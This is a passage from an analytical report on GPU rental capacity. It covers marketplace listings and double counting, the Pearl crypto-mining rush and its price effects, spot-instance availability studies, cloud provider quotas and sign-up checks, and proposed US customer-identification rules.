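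The word "available" is also ambiguous. In May 2026, AMBCrypto (2026) reported that the number of GPUs available on Akash had fallen to 217. If that counted only idle GPUs, many more GPUs were idle then than in June. If it counted all GPUs on the network, the network grew by 32 GPUs in the following weeks.

Planned GPU purchases don't count as current capacity either. BlockEden.xyz describes a plan to acquire about 7,200 GB200s for Akash, 29 times as many GPUs as the network had in June.

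A customer may be unable to rent a GPU on Akash even when it is idle. Akash uses a reverse auction, in which the customer describes the machine they want and gets one only if a provider bids to supply it. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe testing the marketplace for an earlier edition of SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ratings. Akash showed 64 active providers and many consumer cards, but the testers could not get an H100 or H200. They then requested an RTX 4090 and gave up after a few hours without a bid.

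This was one test, and the network has changed since. Polkachu's *Core Engineering* (2026) reproduces a proposal to fund work in the second quarter of 2026, including on-chain verification of providers and support for InfiniBand, a fast network for connecting servers. So Akash was still developing parts of its verification and cluster support in 2026, years after it began listing GPUs.

Akash is also trying to attract individual owners through Homenode, a program that lets people connect an RTX 4090, RTX 5090 or RTX 6000 Ada from home (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). Homenode was in early testing in spring 2026, and Javed doesn't say how many cards it had added. If the program succeeds, Akash's total could grow quickly without any new H100s.

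### GPU.net and double listing

GPU.net, another crypto-focused marketplace, advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent some of them for the same edition of ClusterMAX and describe the results in *GPU.net*. The site listed H100s at $2.15 an hour, but all of the H100 and H200 SXM machines appeared unavailable, and attempts to book them produced an error. The testers eventually got a machine with one H100 PCIe and another with two L40S cards, a less powerful data-center model. Each started in about two minutes.

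The testers got three GPUs, but more may have been available, since they were reviewing the service and did not try to rent everything on it. Still, the result shows that a large total is weak evidence that a customer can rent a particular GPU model. The test also predates the ratings Nanos and colleagues published in September 2026, so GPU.net's stock may have changed.

The H100 was in a Montreal data center belonging to NexGen Cloud, which rents out GPUs under the name Hyperstack. The L40S machine was in a Melbourne data center belonging to Sharon AI. Both companies run their own GPU clouds, so GPU.net was reselling their capacity, and its total probably included GPUs that they also offered to their own customers.

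Double listing makes sense for owners because an idle machine earns nothing and a second site brings more potential customers. But adding up the totals from several sites then counts some GPUs more than once. If a provider lists the same 100 idle GPUs on its own site and four marketplaces, the five sites show a total of 500 GPUs, but only 100 are available to rent.

Double listing may also explain some failed bookings. After a customer rents a machine through one site, the other sites continue to advertise it until they remove it from their listings. GPU.net's errors may have had a different cause, such as a software fault.

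Outsiders often can't correct for the overlap because marketplaces hide the owners. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai* that when they rented a machine in Czechia, the site gave its location but not the company operating it. They looked up its IP address and narrowed the operator down to two likely companies. Doing this for thousands of machines would require renting them, or at least getting their addresses.

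Listing counts can still set limits on the total. If three sites list 40, 60 and 100 free GPUs of the same model, there are at least 100 different GPUs if the listings overlap completely, and at most 200 if they don't overlap at all. These limits hold only if each site counts its free GPUs correctly and counts each one once. Offers on Vast.ai can overlap, so the same GPU may be counted more than once.

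### Consumer and data-center cards

A total is also of little use unless it separates consumer cards from data-center GPUs. Basu's study classified 8,012 workers in a token network's mining pool by how fast they performed the mining calculation. Only 289 (3.6%) were at least as fast as an H100. The method is approximate and puts the A100 in the same class as the RTX 3090. Miners favor cheap cards, so the share of data-center GPUs is probably higher on a rental marketplace than in this pool.

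Converting different cards into a single unit can hide which cards a network contains. Basu estimates the whole mining network at about 320,000 "GPU-equivalents", its total computing power divided by that of an RTX 3090. The actual number of cards would be lower if many were faster than a 3090. Even a network of that size could contain few cards capable of running a large model.

The counts on Vast.ai were less one-sided. On November 14, overfeed.news showed 107 offers for GPUs with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 69 for the RTX 3090 and 5090 combined. But 48 of the 107 were for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation and server card. It has more memory than an H100 and typically cost about half as much to rent. A buyer who needed one high-memory GPU had a better chance of finding this card than an H100. The RTX PRO 6000 lacks the fast direct links that H100 SXM cards have, so it is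 less useful for a model that has to run on several cards.

Consumer cards also cost less per gigabyte of memory. Ten RTX 3090s at $0.20 an hour each cost less than one H100 and have 240 gigabytes in total, three times as much as the H100, but each card has only 24.

### Why single machines do not add up to a cluster

Some jobs can easily use scattered machines. If a model fits on one GPU, a customer with 50 GPUs can run 50 copies, even if the machines are in different buildings. For this kind of work, the total number of GPUs is a fair measure of capacity, as long as none are counted twice.

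Training a large model is different because the GPUs have to exchange results constantly. If they belonged to different owners and were connected only over the internet, they would spend most of their time waiting for each other's results.

Software is also an obstacle. Vast.ai customers generally receive a container, a closed-off environment on a machine that someone else controls. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found that this rules out the usual ways of running Slurm or Kubernetes, the standard programs for distributing work across many servers. Of the two machines they rented through GPU.net, one had GPU drivers but not Docker, a common program for running containers, and the other had Docker but no drivers. A customer can fix this by hand on two machines, but fifty would take much more work or an automated setup that handles every variation.

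Reliability also falls as machines are added. If each machine works 99% of the time and failures are independent, eight machines will all be working at once 92% of the time, and fifty only 61% of the time. A job spread across all the machines stops whenever one fails, unless its software can continue without the failed machine. Rentals from different owners also end on different dates, so the customer has to keep finding replacements.

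Vast.ai rents clusters only to customers who ask the company directly, and its public count of single machines doesn't show whether a cluster is available.

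## Demand surges and spot interruptions: how supply responds to sudden buying

How a market responds to sudden bulk renting depends on its liquidity, meaning how many GPUs a buyer can rent at once before the price jumps or the machines run out. A count of listed machines doesn't measure this. Suppose a marketplace has ten idle cards at $0.15 an hour, five at $0.20 and five at $0.30. A buyer who rents ten pays $0.15 an hour for each, while one who rents all twenty pays an average of $0.20 and leaves none for the next customer. Economists use the term "price impact" for a buyer's effect on the price.

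Some of the best evidence on the liquidity of GPU marketplaces comes from cryptocurrency miners, who rented large numbers of cards in May 2026.

### The Pearl mining rush

Pearl is a blockchain that rewards miners with a coin, PRL, for multiplying large matrices. AI models rely on the same arithmetic, so miners use GPUs. In *Pearl (PRL)*, Philpot (2026) describes the mining rush as arbitrage, in which miners rented consumer cards for well under a dollar an hour and kept the difference between the rent and the value of the coins. Most of the mining ran on RTX 4090s and 5090s rented from services such as Runpod and Vast.ai, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026).

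The rush began after May 15, when a mining program called alpha-miner became public. That day, Together AI (2026), a cloud company that runs open models for customers, launched a discounted service with Pearl's developers. PRL rose from $0.30 on May 22 to about $1.70 within a week.

Basu found that the median price of budget cards on Vast.ai rose 38% after Pearl's arrival, and their utilization rose from 57% to 94%.

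| GPU | Price before | Price after | Change | Utilization before | Utilization after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3070 | 0.05 | 0.09 | +80% | 56% | 92% |
| RTX 3080 | 0.09 | 0.12 | +42% | 49% | 95% |
| RTX 3090 | 0.15 | 0.20 | +31% | 60% | 97% |
| RTX A4000 | 0.09 | 0.12 | +40% | 47% | 87% |
| RTX 4090 | 0.34 | 0.51 | +53% | 64% | 97% |
| Budget average | – | – | +38% | 57% | 94% |

The average is hard to reproduce, because four of the five cards in the table rose by more than 38%. It presumably includes cards missing from the table. Basu also reports that the RTX 3090's price rose from $0.145 to $0.276 (90%) in the two weeks after May 15. This differs from the table's figure, possibly because the table averages over a longer period.

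Basu estimates that miners took 740 machines, which is the 37-point rise in utilization multiplied by an estimated 2,000 budget machines. Outsiders have to estimate the size of the fleet because only owners who rent out machines can see Vast.ai's history of supply and demand, according to its documentation page *Market metrics*. The estimate of 2,000 may be too low. Basu found at least 64 offers for the RTX 3090 on May 31. If those were the idle 3%, the site had about 2,100 RTX 3090s alone, although overlapping offers could inflate that number.

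The estimate also depends on when mining began. Basu says Pearl launched in March, but Philpot gives April 27. RTX 3090 utilization had already climbed from 57% to 77% before the mining program came out, and some of that rise may have come from the general GPU shortage that spring. If miners caused only the later rise, from 77% to 95%, and other budget cards followed the same pattern, then miners took about 360 machines rather than 740.

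These numbers are rough, and Basu is a single author studying a short period. But the evidence strongly suggests that people with no contracts or reserved capacity rented a large part of this segment within weeks, more than a third by Basu's estimate, and nearly exhausted it. Because they were many separate customers, the rush doesn't show that one account could have rented as much.

A small buyer could probably still find a card. The cheapest RTX 3090 on May 31 cost $0.16 an hour, barely more than before the rush, although the median offer was $0.34.

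### How much of the price rise came from miners

AI demand was growing at the same time, so Basu separates the two causes with difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in a group that an event affected with the change in a similar group that it didn't, and attributes the difference to the event. Prices rose 38% for budget cards and about 15% for H100s and H200s, which miners used less, so Basu attributes 23 percentage points of the budget-card increase to Pearl. For a card that cost $0.100 before the rush, general demand alone would have raised the price to $0.115, and mining raised it further to $0.138.

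This works only if both groups' prices would have risen equally without the miners (the parallel-trends assumption). Basu supports it by noting that budget prices had been flat for six months. But SemiAnalysis found that H100 contract prices rose over the winter, which suggests that the two groups' prices were already diverging, although contract prices differ from marketplace prices. If so, general demand might have added less than 15% to budget prices, and miners more than 23 points.

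Miners also used some data-center GPUs. Pearl's official mining pool accepts only H100s and H200s, according to Philpot, and Basu calculates a 9% profit on a rented H100 at the June coin price. If miners helped raise the prices of these GPUs, subtracting the full 15% removes part of the miners' effect.

Customers who couldn't get an H100 may also have switched to cheaper cards, which would have raised budget prices without any mining. The sharp rise after May 15 makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Whatever the cause, a new buyer faced higher prices and few idle machines.

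### From idle machines to a full market

Elasticity measures how strongly quantity responds to price. An elasticity of one means that a 1% higher price goes with 1% more machines rented. Basu describes the market's response as "near-unit elasticity", comparing the 37-point rise in utilization with the 38% rise in price. But going from 57% to 94% means that customers rented 65% more machines, if the fleet stayed the same size. The number rented grew by a factor of 1.65 and the price by a factor of 1.38, which gives:

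**Elasticity = ln(1.65) / ln(1.38) ≈ 1.55**

Supply therefore responded more strongly than Basu's comparison suggests. But the average combines two very different stages, which the RTX 3090 figures show separately. Utilization first rose from 57% to 77% while the price stayed near $0.15, because idle machines absorbed the early demand. It then rose from 77% to 95% or more as the price nearly doubled, an elasticity of only about 0.33, because later customers had to compete for the remaining machines.

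By the end of the rush, only about 120 budget machines were left to rent at any price until owners added more. A buyer who wanted 100 could probably have rented them at close to the normal price before the rush, but afterward would have needed most of the remaining stock.

Higher prices should attract more owners. If they did, Basu's estimate of 740 is too low, because it assumes the fleet stayed the same size. For example, if the fleet had grown from 2,000 to 2,400 machines, the number in use would have risen by about 1,100.

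But a surge can also reduce supply. Basu describes a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl and reported earning $220 a day. That is $1.83 per GPU-hour, compared with a median RTX 5090 offer of $1.20 at the end of May. Owners had little reason to rent out a card if they could earn more by mining with it.

Existing customers may also have left as prices rose. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates of how much cloud customers cut their use when prices rise. The elasticities are 1.2 for AWS in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 in more recent work, and about 0.5 in a study of spot and on-demand rental. At elasticities of 0.5 to 0.94, a 38% price rise would cut existing customers' use by 15% to 26%. That would free 170 to 300 of the roughly 1,140 budget machines already in use, so miners could have held 900 to 1,040 machines even though total use rose by only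 740. None of these estimates is specific to consumer GPUs, so the calculation shows only the likely scale.

The rush also made mining less profitable, because Pearl pays out a limited number of coins and each card earns less as more join. Tom's Hardware reported that an RTX 5090's estimated revenue fell from $33.80 to $17.19 a day. The lower figure is $0.72 an hour, well below the $1.20 median offer. Overfeed.news put the typical RTX 5090 price at $0.67 an hour in mid-November, which suggests the price increase didn't last, though its method may differ from Basu's.

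Prices can also jump without miners. The investor Tunguz reported that an index of B200 rental prices rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. Tunguz links the jumps to releases of new AI models, but new models come out so often that some releases would coincide with price increases by chance.

### Spot GPUs on the large clouds

Hyperscalers offer spot instances at discounts of up to 90%, but only from idle capacity. The results of spot requests therefore give outsiders a rare view of spare capacity, though they don't show how many on-demand machines are free.

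Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) monitored spot GPUs in one AWS region in the western United States from March 13 to 18, 2026, for *ShuntServe*. H100s were available only 28.64% of the time, or about 41 of the 144 hours. The researchers never obtained a B200. Machines with less powerful GPUs (the A10G, L4 and L40S) were often available when the high-end ones were not.

These six days cover one region and fell during the worst of the shortage. SemiAnalysis reported that some customers did get B200 spot instances at AWS that spring.

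On Google Cloud, availability depended heavily on location. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia et al., 2026) tracked 16 single-H100 machines in each of 13 zones, which are separate parts of Google's data-center regions. It calculated how long a job that needed all 16 could run before losing one. The median ranged from under an hour in one zone to over 20 hours in another. One zone usually had machines at night but not during the day, and another went from highly available to unavailable halfway through the study.

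Interruptions also came in bursts. In one zone, 90% of them fell within 85 hours of a 15-day period, less than a quarter of the time. A machine that had already run for a long time was likely to keep running for longer than a new one. The zone with the longest runs charged close to the on-demand price, four times as much as the cheapest zone, so a buyer there gave up most of the spot discount.

Li and colleagues published their results in January 2026, so their data predate the worst of the shortage. Independent checks are difficult because Google Cloud doesn't publish availability records, as *Exploiting Spot Instances for Time-Critical Cloud Workloads Using Optimal Randomized Strategies* (2026) points out.

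A provider that is running short tends to turn away new requests before it takes back machines already in use, so new customers fare worse than those who already have machines. In *Ding-Dong Ditch*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) made 336,033 spot requests on AWS and Azure while keeping groups of machines running. Their study covered 68 machine types, including many without GPUs. In 22% of the AWS checks, the number of machines running was higher than the number of new requests that succeeded. The reverse was true in fewer than 1%.

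When the provider takes machines back, it often takes several at once. Kim and colleagues recorded 2,635 interruptions. When machines of the same type in the same zone were interrupted, the nearest two interruptions came within three minutes of each other in 92.9% of cases. Ten identical machines in one zone therefore offer much less protection against interruptions than ten in different places.

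An older study, *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), shows the same problem from the provider's side. The eviction rate for spot tasks on an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs averaged about 49.5% in October 2024. It peaked at 93.53% in the late morning and fell to 2.31% at quiet times.

In Alibaba's cluster, tasks that needed eight GPUs waited a median of 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as tasks that needed one. Yet only about 74% of the A100s and 68% of the H800s (a version of the H100 made for China) were allocated. Some of the free GPUs were scattered across partly occupied nodes, so tasks that needed a whole node couldn't use them. A public spot market may work differently, but the same fragmentation could affect any customer who needs a full node.

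None of these studies shows how many spot GPUs a buyer could get in total. Kim and colleagues requested ten machines of each type at a time, and Li and colleagues tracked 16 per zone. A zone that filled those requests might have had no GPUs left or hundreds more.

### Keeping a model running through interruptions

Spot customers get 30 seconds to two minutes' notice before they lose a machine, which is usually less time than it takes to load a large model onto a replacement. Li and colleagues say that restarting the training of a 14-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs takes five to ten minutes. A ten-minute restart wastes a sixth of the job's paid time if each machine lasts an hour, but less than 1% if each lasts 20 hours. Getting a replacement may also take hours or days. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a region can run out of spot machines for 72 hours.

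Interruptions cause less damage if the customer regularly saves progress somewhere other than the rented machine. A training job can then resume from its last saved state, and a job processing a batch of documents can continue from the first unprocessed one. But moving the saved files can be expensive. For a 14-billion-parameter training job with 500 gigabytes of saved data, Li and colleagues put the transfer cost at roughly $10 from the United States to Europe and $40 from Asia to the United States.

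A model spread across several machines is more fragile because losing one machine stops them all. The lost machine also holds part of the model's working memory for the answers in progress. Jeong and colleagues built a system that starts preparing a replacement as soon as the warning arrives, while the old machines continue to answer requests. It then rebuilds the lost memory from the original requests and the text already generated. If the replacement is ready before the notice period ends, users see almost no downtime.

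The researchers tested the system with Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, on nine machines with a mix of 24 L4, A10G and L40S cards. For the interruption tests, they replayed a particularly volatile 50 minutes from their March data. The system was about 32% more cost-efficient than on-demand machines, much less than the advertised spot discount of up to 90%.

A buyer who can't get H100s may therefore be able to run a fairly large model on weaker spot cards. But the 24 cards had only 672 gigabytes of memory combined, too little for a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The software must also be able to divide a model unevenly among different cards, or the slowest card delays the rest.

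If the model fits on one machine, the customer can instead run separate copies in several regions. Li and colleagues found that regions rarely lost their spot machines at the same time, and that at least one of six regions had machines about 99% of the time. Six regions would provide much less protection if each had H100s only 28.64% of the time, as in the AWS region Jeong and colleagues studied. Even if shortages in different regions were unrelated, at least one of the six would have an H100 only 87% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 14 regions. In a worldwide shortage, regions are likely to run out together, so availability would be lower than these estimates.

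Customers who lose a spot machine usually switch to an on-demand one. Li and colleagues' system does this when spot capacity runs out and a deadline is close, because they assume on-demand machines are always available. During the shortage of early 2026 these machines were often unavailable, so a customer who lost a spot H100 might have been unable to replace it.

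## Provider documents: sign-up checks, payment terms and quotas

Account limits can stop a customer from renting GPUs even when they are available. At the three largest clouds, a new account's limit for high-end GPUs is often zero, and the customer has to request an increase. Smaller sellers may instead cap the number of GPUs a customer can rent, or let customers spend only what they have prepaid. Companies wrote most of these rules to avoid unpaid bills, fraud and shortages. The rules can also limit how much an anonymous buyer rents, even if the seller never learns who the buyer is.

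### What an account needs at sign-up

For a standard account, AWS asks for an email address, contact information, a payment method, a billing address and a phone number. The customer enters a code received by phone, and the account usually becomes active within minutes but can take up to 24 hours. AWS says it asks for a card to confirm the account is authentic and prevent fraud. It tests the card with a $1 charge, which it later refunds.

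AWS calls the phone step "identity verification", but entering the code shows only that the customer can receive messages or calls at that number. Similarly, a successful $1 charge shows that the card works, but not that the customer owns it or that the bank would approve a bill of $10,000.

According to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, AWS introduced a second way to sign up in October 2026 and was still releasing it to a limited number of customers. Customers can use an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login, and most don't have to provide a payment method. In some cases AWS asks for more information, "such as a payment method, to verify your identity", although a card identifies its holder to the bank rather than to AWS.

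AWS's easier sign-up gives customers little access to GPUs. New customers start on a free plan that lasts up to six months and comes with up to $200 in credits. The machine types that AWS lists for this plan are all small and have no GPU. The full credits would otherwise cover about 70 hours on one H100 at $2.84 an hour. Customers who use the new sign-up also can't buy Capacity Blocks, AWS's short GPU reservations, until they are on the paid plan and have activated, at no charge, what AWS calls advanced features.

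Microsoft similarly doesn't raise the limits on Azure free trials, so a customer who wants more capacity has to switch to a pay-as-you-go subscription.

A customer on AWS's new paid plan can also set a monthly spending limit, starting at $20. If a project reaches the limit, AWS stops its machines until the next month. The limit protects customers from surprise bills but doesn't restrict a buyer who wants to spend more, because the buyer chooses it and can raise it.

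### How the large clouds count GPUs

AWS measures its on-demand quotas in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), which are shares of a server's ordinary processors. Every GPU machine comes with a fixed number of vCPUs. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* describes a separate quota for each group of machine types in each region, and high-end GPUs belong to the "P" group. A customer can run any mix of machines in a group as long as their combined vCPUs stay within the quota.

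AWS sets these quotas in vCPUs, so the same quota can allow different numbers of GPUs. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* lists 96 vCPUs for a machine with eight A100s, 16 for one with a single H100, and 192 for one with eight B200s. A quota of 192 vCPUs would cover 16 A100s, 12 H100s or 8 B200s. It allows more of the older, slower GPUs, so it is a poor measure of computing power.

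Google Cloud's quotas limit the number of GPUs directly, and a customer needs two kinds. *Allocation quotas* describes one quota for each GPU model in each region and another for all GPUs in all regions combined. A customer with a quota of 16 H100s in one region but a worldwide quota of four GPUs can run only four.

Google also has separate quotas for spot machines and for customers who commit to a contract. The H100 and older models also have a standard quota, but the H200, B200, GB200 and GB300 don't, so a small customer who wants one of these newer chips can't ask for a larger standard quota.

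According to Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*, Azure sets two limits on the number of vCPUs an account can use in a region. One covers each family of machine types, and the other covers all machines. A sample account in the guide is using 29 of its 100 vCPUs in the region, so it can start machines with a total of only 71 more, even if one machine family has an unused quota of 100.

A customer may not be able to use their whole quota. Azure counts machines that the customer has shut down but not deleted toward the quota, whereas AWS doesn't count stopped machines. When a customer uses Azure Machine Learning to put a model online, Azure also reserves an extra 20% of quota for upgrades on many machine types. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* gives the required quota as 1.2 times the number of machines, rounded up. A customer with a quota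 for 10 machines could use only 8, because 9 would require a quota for 11.

### What a new account may run

AWS's default quota for high-end GPUs is zero. In August 2026, the guide for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, gave a default of zero for on-demand P machines and for the "G" group, which has less powerful GPUs. In May 2026, a list on AWS Fundamentals, an independent website, showed the same defaults for AWS more broadly. The default is also zero for AWS's own AI chips.

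| Provider | What the limit covers | Default for a new account |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | On-demand machines with high-end GPUs | 0 vCPUs |
| AWS | Spot machines with high-end GPUs | 0 vCPUs |
| AWS | Capacity Blocks of H100s, H200s or B200s | 0 blocks |
| AWS | Ordinary on-demand machines | 5 vCPUs |
| Azure, pay-as-you-go | All machines in a region | 20 vCPUs |
| Azure, enterprise agreement | All machines in a region | 350 vCPUs |
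| Azure Machine Learning | Dedicated machines with specialized GPUs | 0 vCPUs in some or all cases |

Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* gives the general Azure figures. A pay-as-you-go customer starts with a quota of 20 vCPUs. Azure's smallest H100 machine has 40, so this customer could not rent one even with quota for that machine family. An enterprise customer's 350 vCPUs would be enough for eight of these machines if the family quota were as large.

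Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning guide for its cloud in China says that the default GPU quota is zero. *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)*, which covers Azure elsewhere, says only that the default might be zero for specialized GPU families. The China guide also gives a default limit of 100 to 3,000 vCPUs, shared across all machine families, for low-priority machines, which Azure can take back. It is unclear how many GPUs a new customer could run under this limit, because Azure also blocks some subscriptions from using certain machine types.

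Google says that new accounts have a worldwide GPU limit and that quotas differ between projects, but it doesn't publish one default that applies to everyone. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer with active billing reported a worldwide limit of zero.

AWS's defaults used to be much higher. In an older post, the consultancy Cloudsoft gave the documented default for P machines as 128 vCPUs, enough for eight of today's single-H100 machines. The default for ordinary machines also fell, from 1,152 vCPUs to five, so the shortage of AI chips can't fully explain the change. AWS probably also wanted to limit the damage from fraudulent or hijacked accounts.

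If these defaults apply, a new AWS customer can't rent any GPUs from AWS on the first day, even with a large budget and idle machines available. In the earlier invented example, the hyperscaler gave the buyer a quota of 64 GPUs. With a quota of zero, the buyer would get only the 20 GPUs from the marketplace and the neocloud, the same total as if the hyperscaler had required identity documents.

### How a quota rises

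AWS and Google raise some quotas as customers use more. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* describes the same automatic increases for spot machines as for on-demand ones. But a customer with a GPU quota of zero can't build up GPU use, so the first increase will usually require a request.

AWS asks customers to describe how they will use the machines. It recommends naming the machine types and saying whether they will run at the same time. It also suggests requesting 10% to 30% more than the planned use. Each request covers one region, so approval in Ohio does not apply in Oregon.

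Microsoft asks for more detail when a customer wants to deploy a model at large scale. The form covers the kind of work, expected traffic, response times, number of machines and schedule, and the customer must confirm that the budget covers the cost. The answers help Microsoft judge whether the request makes sense and plan its capacity, but they don't establish who the customer is.

Two customers' experiences with Google suggest that even small requests can fail. The customer with the worldwide limit of zero wanted one T4 or L4, which are among Google's less powerful GPUs, to adapt a Korean text-to-speech model, and expected to spend about $35 to $140 a month. The website accepted only a new limit "between 0 and 0", and Google's system automatically rejected a request the customer made with a command-line tool.

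miend, in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, described automatic refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff said they couldn't help because it was a personal project and not part of an organization. They suggested technical support, which miend didn't want to pay for.

Customers who get their quota have little reason to post about it, so forum posts can't show how often Google refuses. But miend's case suggests that years of paid bills may not be enough, and that belonging to an organization can matter. An anonymous buyer would probably find it harder to show a connection to a real organization than to pay a bill.

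Azure also limits which machine types a subscription can use in each region, and a larger quota doesn't remove these limits. They depend partly on the kind of subscription, with trial and student subscriptions facing the most restrictions and enterprise subscriptions the fewest. Microsoft's engineers review requests for access to restricted areas by hand and don't promise an answer by a particular date.

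An answer to *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, recommends requesting GPU quota one to three months before it is needed. By that advice, a buyer could wait up to three months for permission to use GPUs, even though opening an account may take minutes.

### Why quota does not guarantee a machine

When a customer tries to start a machine, the provider first checks that the account is within its quota, then looks for a free machine of the right type. Microsoft and Google both warn that there may be no free machine even if the customer has enough quota. Google can run out in one zone while another zone in the same region still has machines.

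According to AWS, a customer who has reached their quota gets the error "InstanceLimitExceeded", while one who requests a machine that isn't available gets "InsufficientInstanceCapacity". Anyone testing how many GPUs a new customer can rent should record which error appears, or they could mistake a new account's quota of zero for a shortage of GPUs.

Quota and capacity are separate limits, but a shortage can affect both. Microsoft bases its quotas partly on its capacity, and the forum answer attributes some refusals to high demand for GPUs. A customer who asks during a shortage may get neither the quota nor the machines. If supply improves, the machines may become free before the customer has the quota to use them.

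Capacity Blocks come closer to a guarantee because the customer reserves specific machines for specific dates. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* says that blocks can start in as little as 30 minutes, that customers can't cancel them, and that they don't count against the on-demand quota. But blocks have their own quotas, which start at zero for H100s and newer chips. The 256-machine maximum covers all of an organization's linked accounts combined.

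AWS requires payment upfront for these blocks, so it doesn't risk an ordinary unpaid bill. At $3 per GPU-hour, a one-day block of 64 eight-GPU machines would cost about $37,000. AWS still starts the quota at zero, which suggests that it also worries about a shortage of machines and about stolen cards, whose owners can dispute the charge later.

### GPU counts, spending caps and prepaid balances

Smaller GPU clouds don't need a separate quota for every chip and region. Parasail's *Quota Management* lists a default limit of four GPUs of any type per user. Customers fill in a form to get more.

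A limit of four GPUs keeps new customers from running some large models. In Parasail's example, a batch job on DeepSeek V3, a large open model, needs eight H100s, so a new customer can't run it even with no other jobs active. Four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 122-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter but not for one with 400 billion.

The limit is the same for every GPU type, so better chips give the customer more capacity. Four B200s, if the customer could get them, would have about 716 gigabytes of memory, more than eight H100s. A limit on the number of GPUs, like one measured in vCPUs, therefore only weakly restricts what a customer can run.

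Other sellers can cap an account's hourly spending. If the cap were $20, a customer could rent seven H100s or 100 RTX 3090s at overfeed.news's typical prices from November 2026. During the Pearl mining rush, the hourly price of an RTX 3090 rose from $0.145 to $0.276, which would have cut the number a customer could rent under this cap from 137 to 72.

A prepaid balance limits total spending rather than the number of GPUs running at once. With $500 and a price of $2.84 per GPU-hour, a customer can rent one H100 for about a week or, if the seller has no other cap, 60 for nearly three hours.

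The table shows typical arrangements, though individual companies differ.

| Seller | Payment | What limits an account | What can raise the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Card, invoice for some companies, or advance payment for short reservations | Quotas by chip type and region | An approved request or a record of use |
| Neocloud or smaller GPU cloud | Card, prepaid balance or contract | A number of GPUs, an hourly spending cap, or a minimum order | A request form or an agreement with sales staff |
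| Marketplace | Usually a prepaid balance | The balance and the machines on offer | More money, or a direct request for a cluster |
| Decentralized network | Usually cryptocurrency paid in advance | The deposit and the owners willing to accept the job | A larger deposit, if suitable machines are free |

Renting a cluster usually involves more review than renting a single machine. Vast.ai, for example, arranges clusters only for customers who contact the company. The seller has to find machines in one place and keep them free for the customer, so it loses more if the customer doesn't pay. A salesperson may ask for a company name, a description of the project and a deposit.

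Hyperscalers can automate more of the purchase process. An AWS customer with enough quota can buy a Capacity Block through the website, so the important review happens when AWS grants the quota.

Invoicing also requires more trust. AWS offers it only to customers with an advanced account and sets the terms for each account. A company that pays by invoice uses AWS on credit, so AWS has a reason to check that the company exists and can afford the bill.

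### Where cryptocurrency fits

AWS instructs customers in its sign-up guide to pay with a credit or debit card. Payment in cryptocurrency is more common on decentralized networks, and some marketplaces also accept it.

Accepting cryptocurrency reduces the seller's risk of losing a payment. A cardholder can dispute a charge weeks later, and if the card was stolen, the seller may lose the money after the customer has already used the GPUs. A confirmed cryptocurrency payment is generally final, which may be why some sellers ask customers who pay this way for so little information.

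The seller's account records and the blockchain still leave a trail, though it can break if the coins pass through a service that mixes customers' funds. If a payment company handles the transfer, it also keeps its own records and may have checked the customer's identity.

A cryptocurrency deposit doesn't guarantee access to GPUs, as SemiAnalysis's failed attempt to rent an RTX 4090 on Akash showed.

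### What the rules protect against

Most cloud customers pay after they use the machines, so a quota works like a credit card limit. If a customer could rent 64 H100s at $3 an hour each for 30 days before paying, the provider could lose about $138,000. With a limit of four GPUs, it could lose $8,640. Microsoft calls an Azure quota "a credit limit", and its *Manage and increase quotas for resources with Azure AI Studio* says that quotas help prevent budget overruns due to fraud.

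This works even if the provider doesn't know the customer's name, as long as it keeps the possible loss small until the customer has paid a few bills. A history of payments is good evidence that the customer will pay the next bill, but the customer could have used a false name the entire time.

Quotas also protect customers whose accounts have been hijacked. Cloudsoft gives the example of a thief who mines cryptocurrency on a stolen account. Checking the original customer's passport would not stop this, because the account belongs to a real and perhaps well-known company. A quota applies to anyone using the account, so it limits both the thief's use and the victim's bill.

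Google says quotas also protect other customers from sudden increases in use. A verified company that unexpectedly starts 1,000 GPUs can cause the same shortage as an anonymous customer, which helps explain why providers limit customers they already know.

A small quota doesn't solve the problem of sanctions, because selling even four GPUs to a person under sanctions may be illegal. The seller needs to know who the customer is to check them against a sanctions list. Checking the name a customer typed in will miss anyone who uses a false name, unless the seller confirms it with documents or another reliable source.

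A provider can therefore have strict size limits and weak identity checks, or the reverse. AWS's default quota of zero prevents a new customer from renting even one H100, though the customer may have given only a phone number and a card. A seller that checked every passport but set no quotas could rent all its GPUs to one customer.

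## Legal texts: what providers must know about their customers

Sellers choose most of these checks themselves. US law forbids them to serve certain customers but does not generally require them to identify every customer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring sellers to identify their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finalized the rule. The export rules that took effect in 2026 are narrower and mainly concern customers in China and a few other countries.

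### The customer identification rule proposed in 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would carry out two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added duties for resellers and required reports on the training of large models.

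The rule would cover US providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers run software they choose. The definition includes free trials, virtual servers and whole machines, so GPU rental falls within it. US companies that resell another provider's capacity would also count as providers. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers would not, because commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order.

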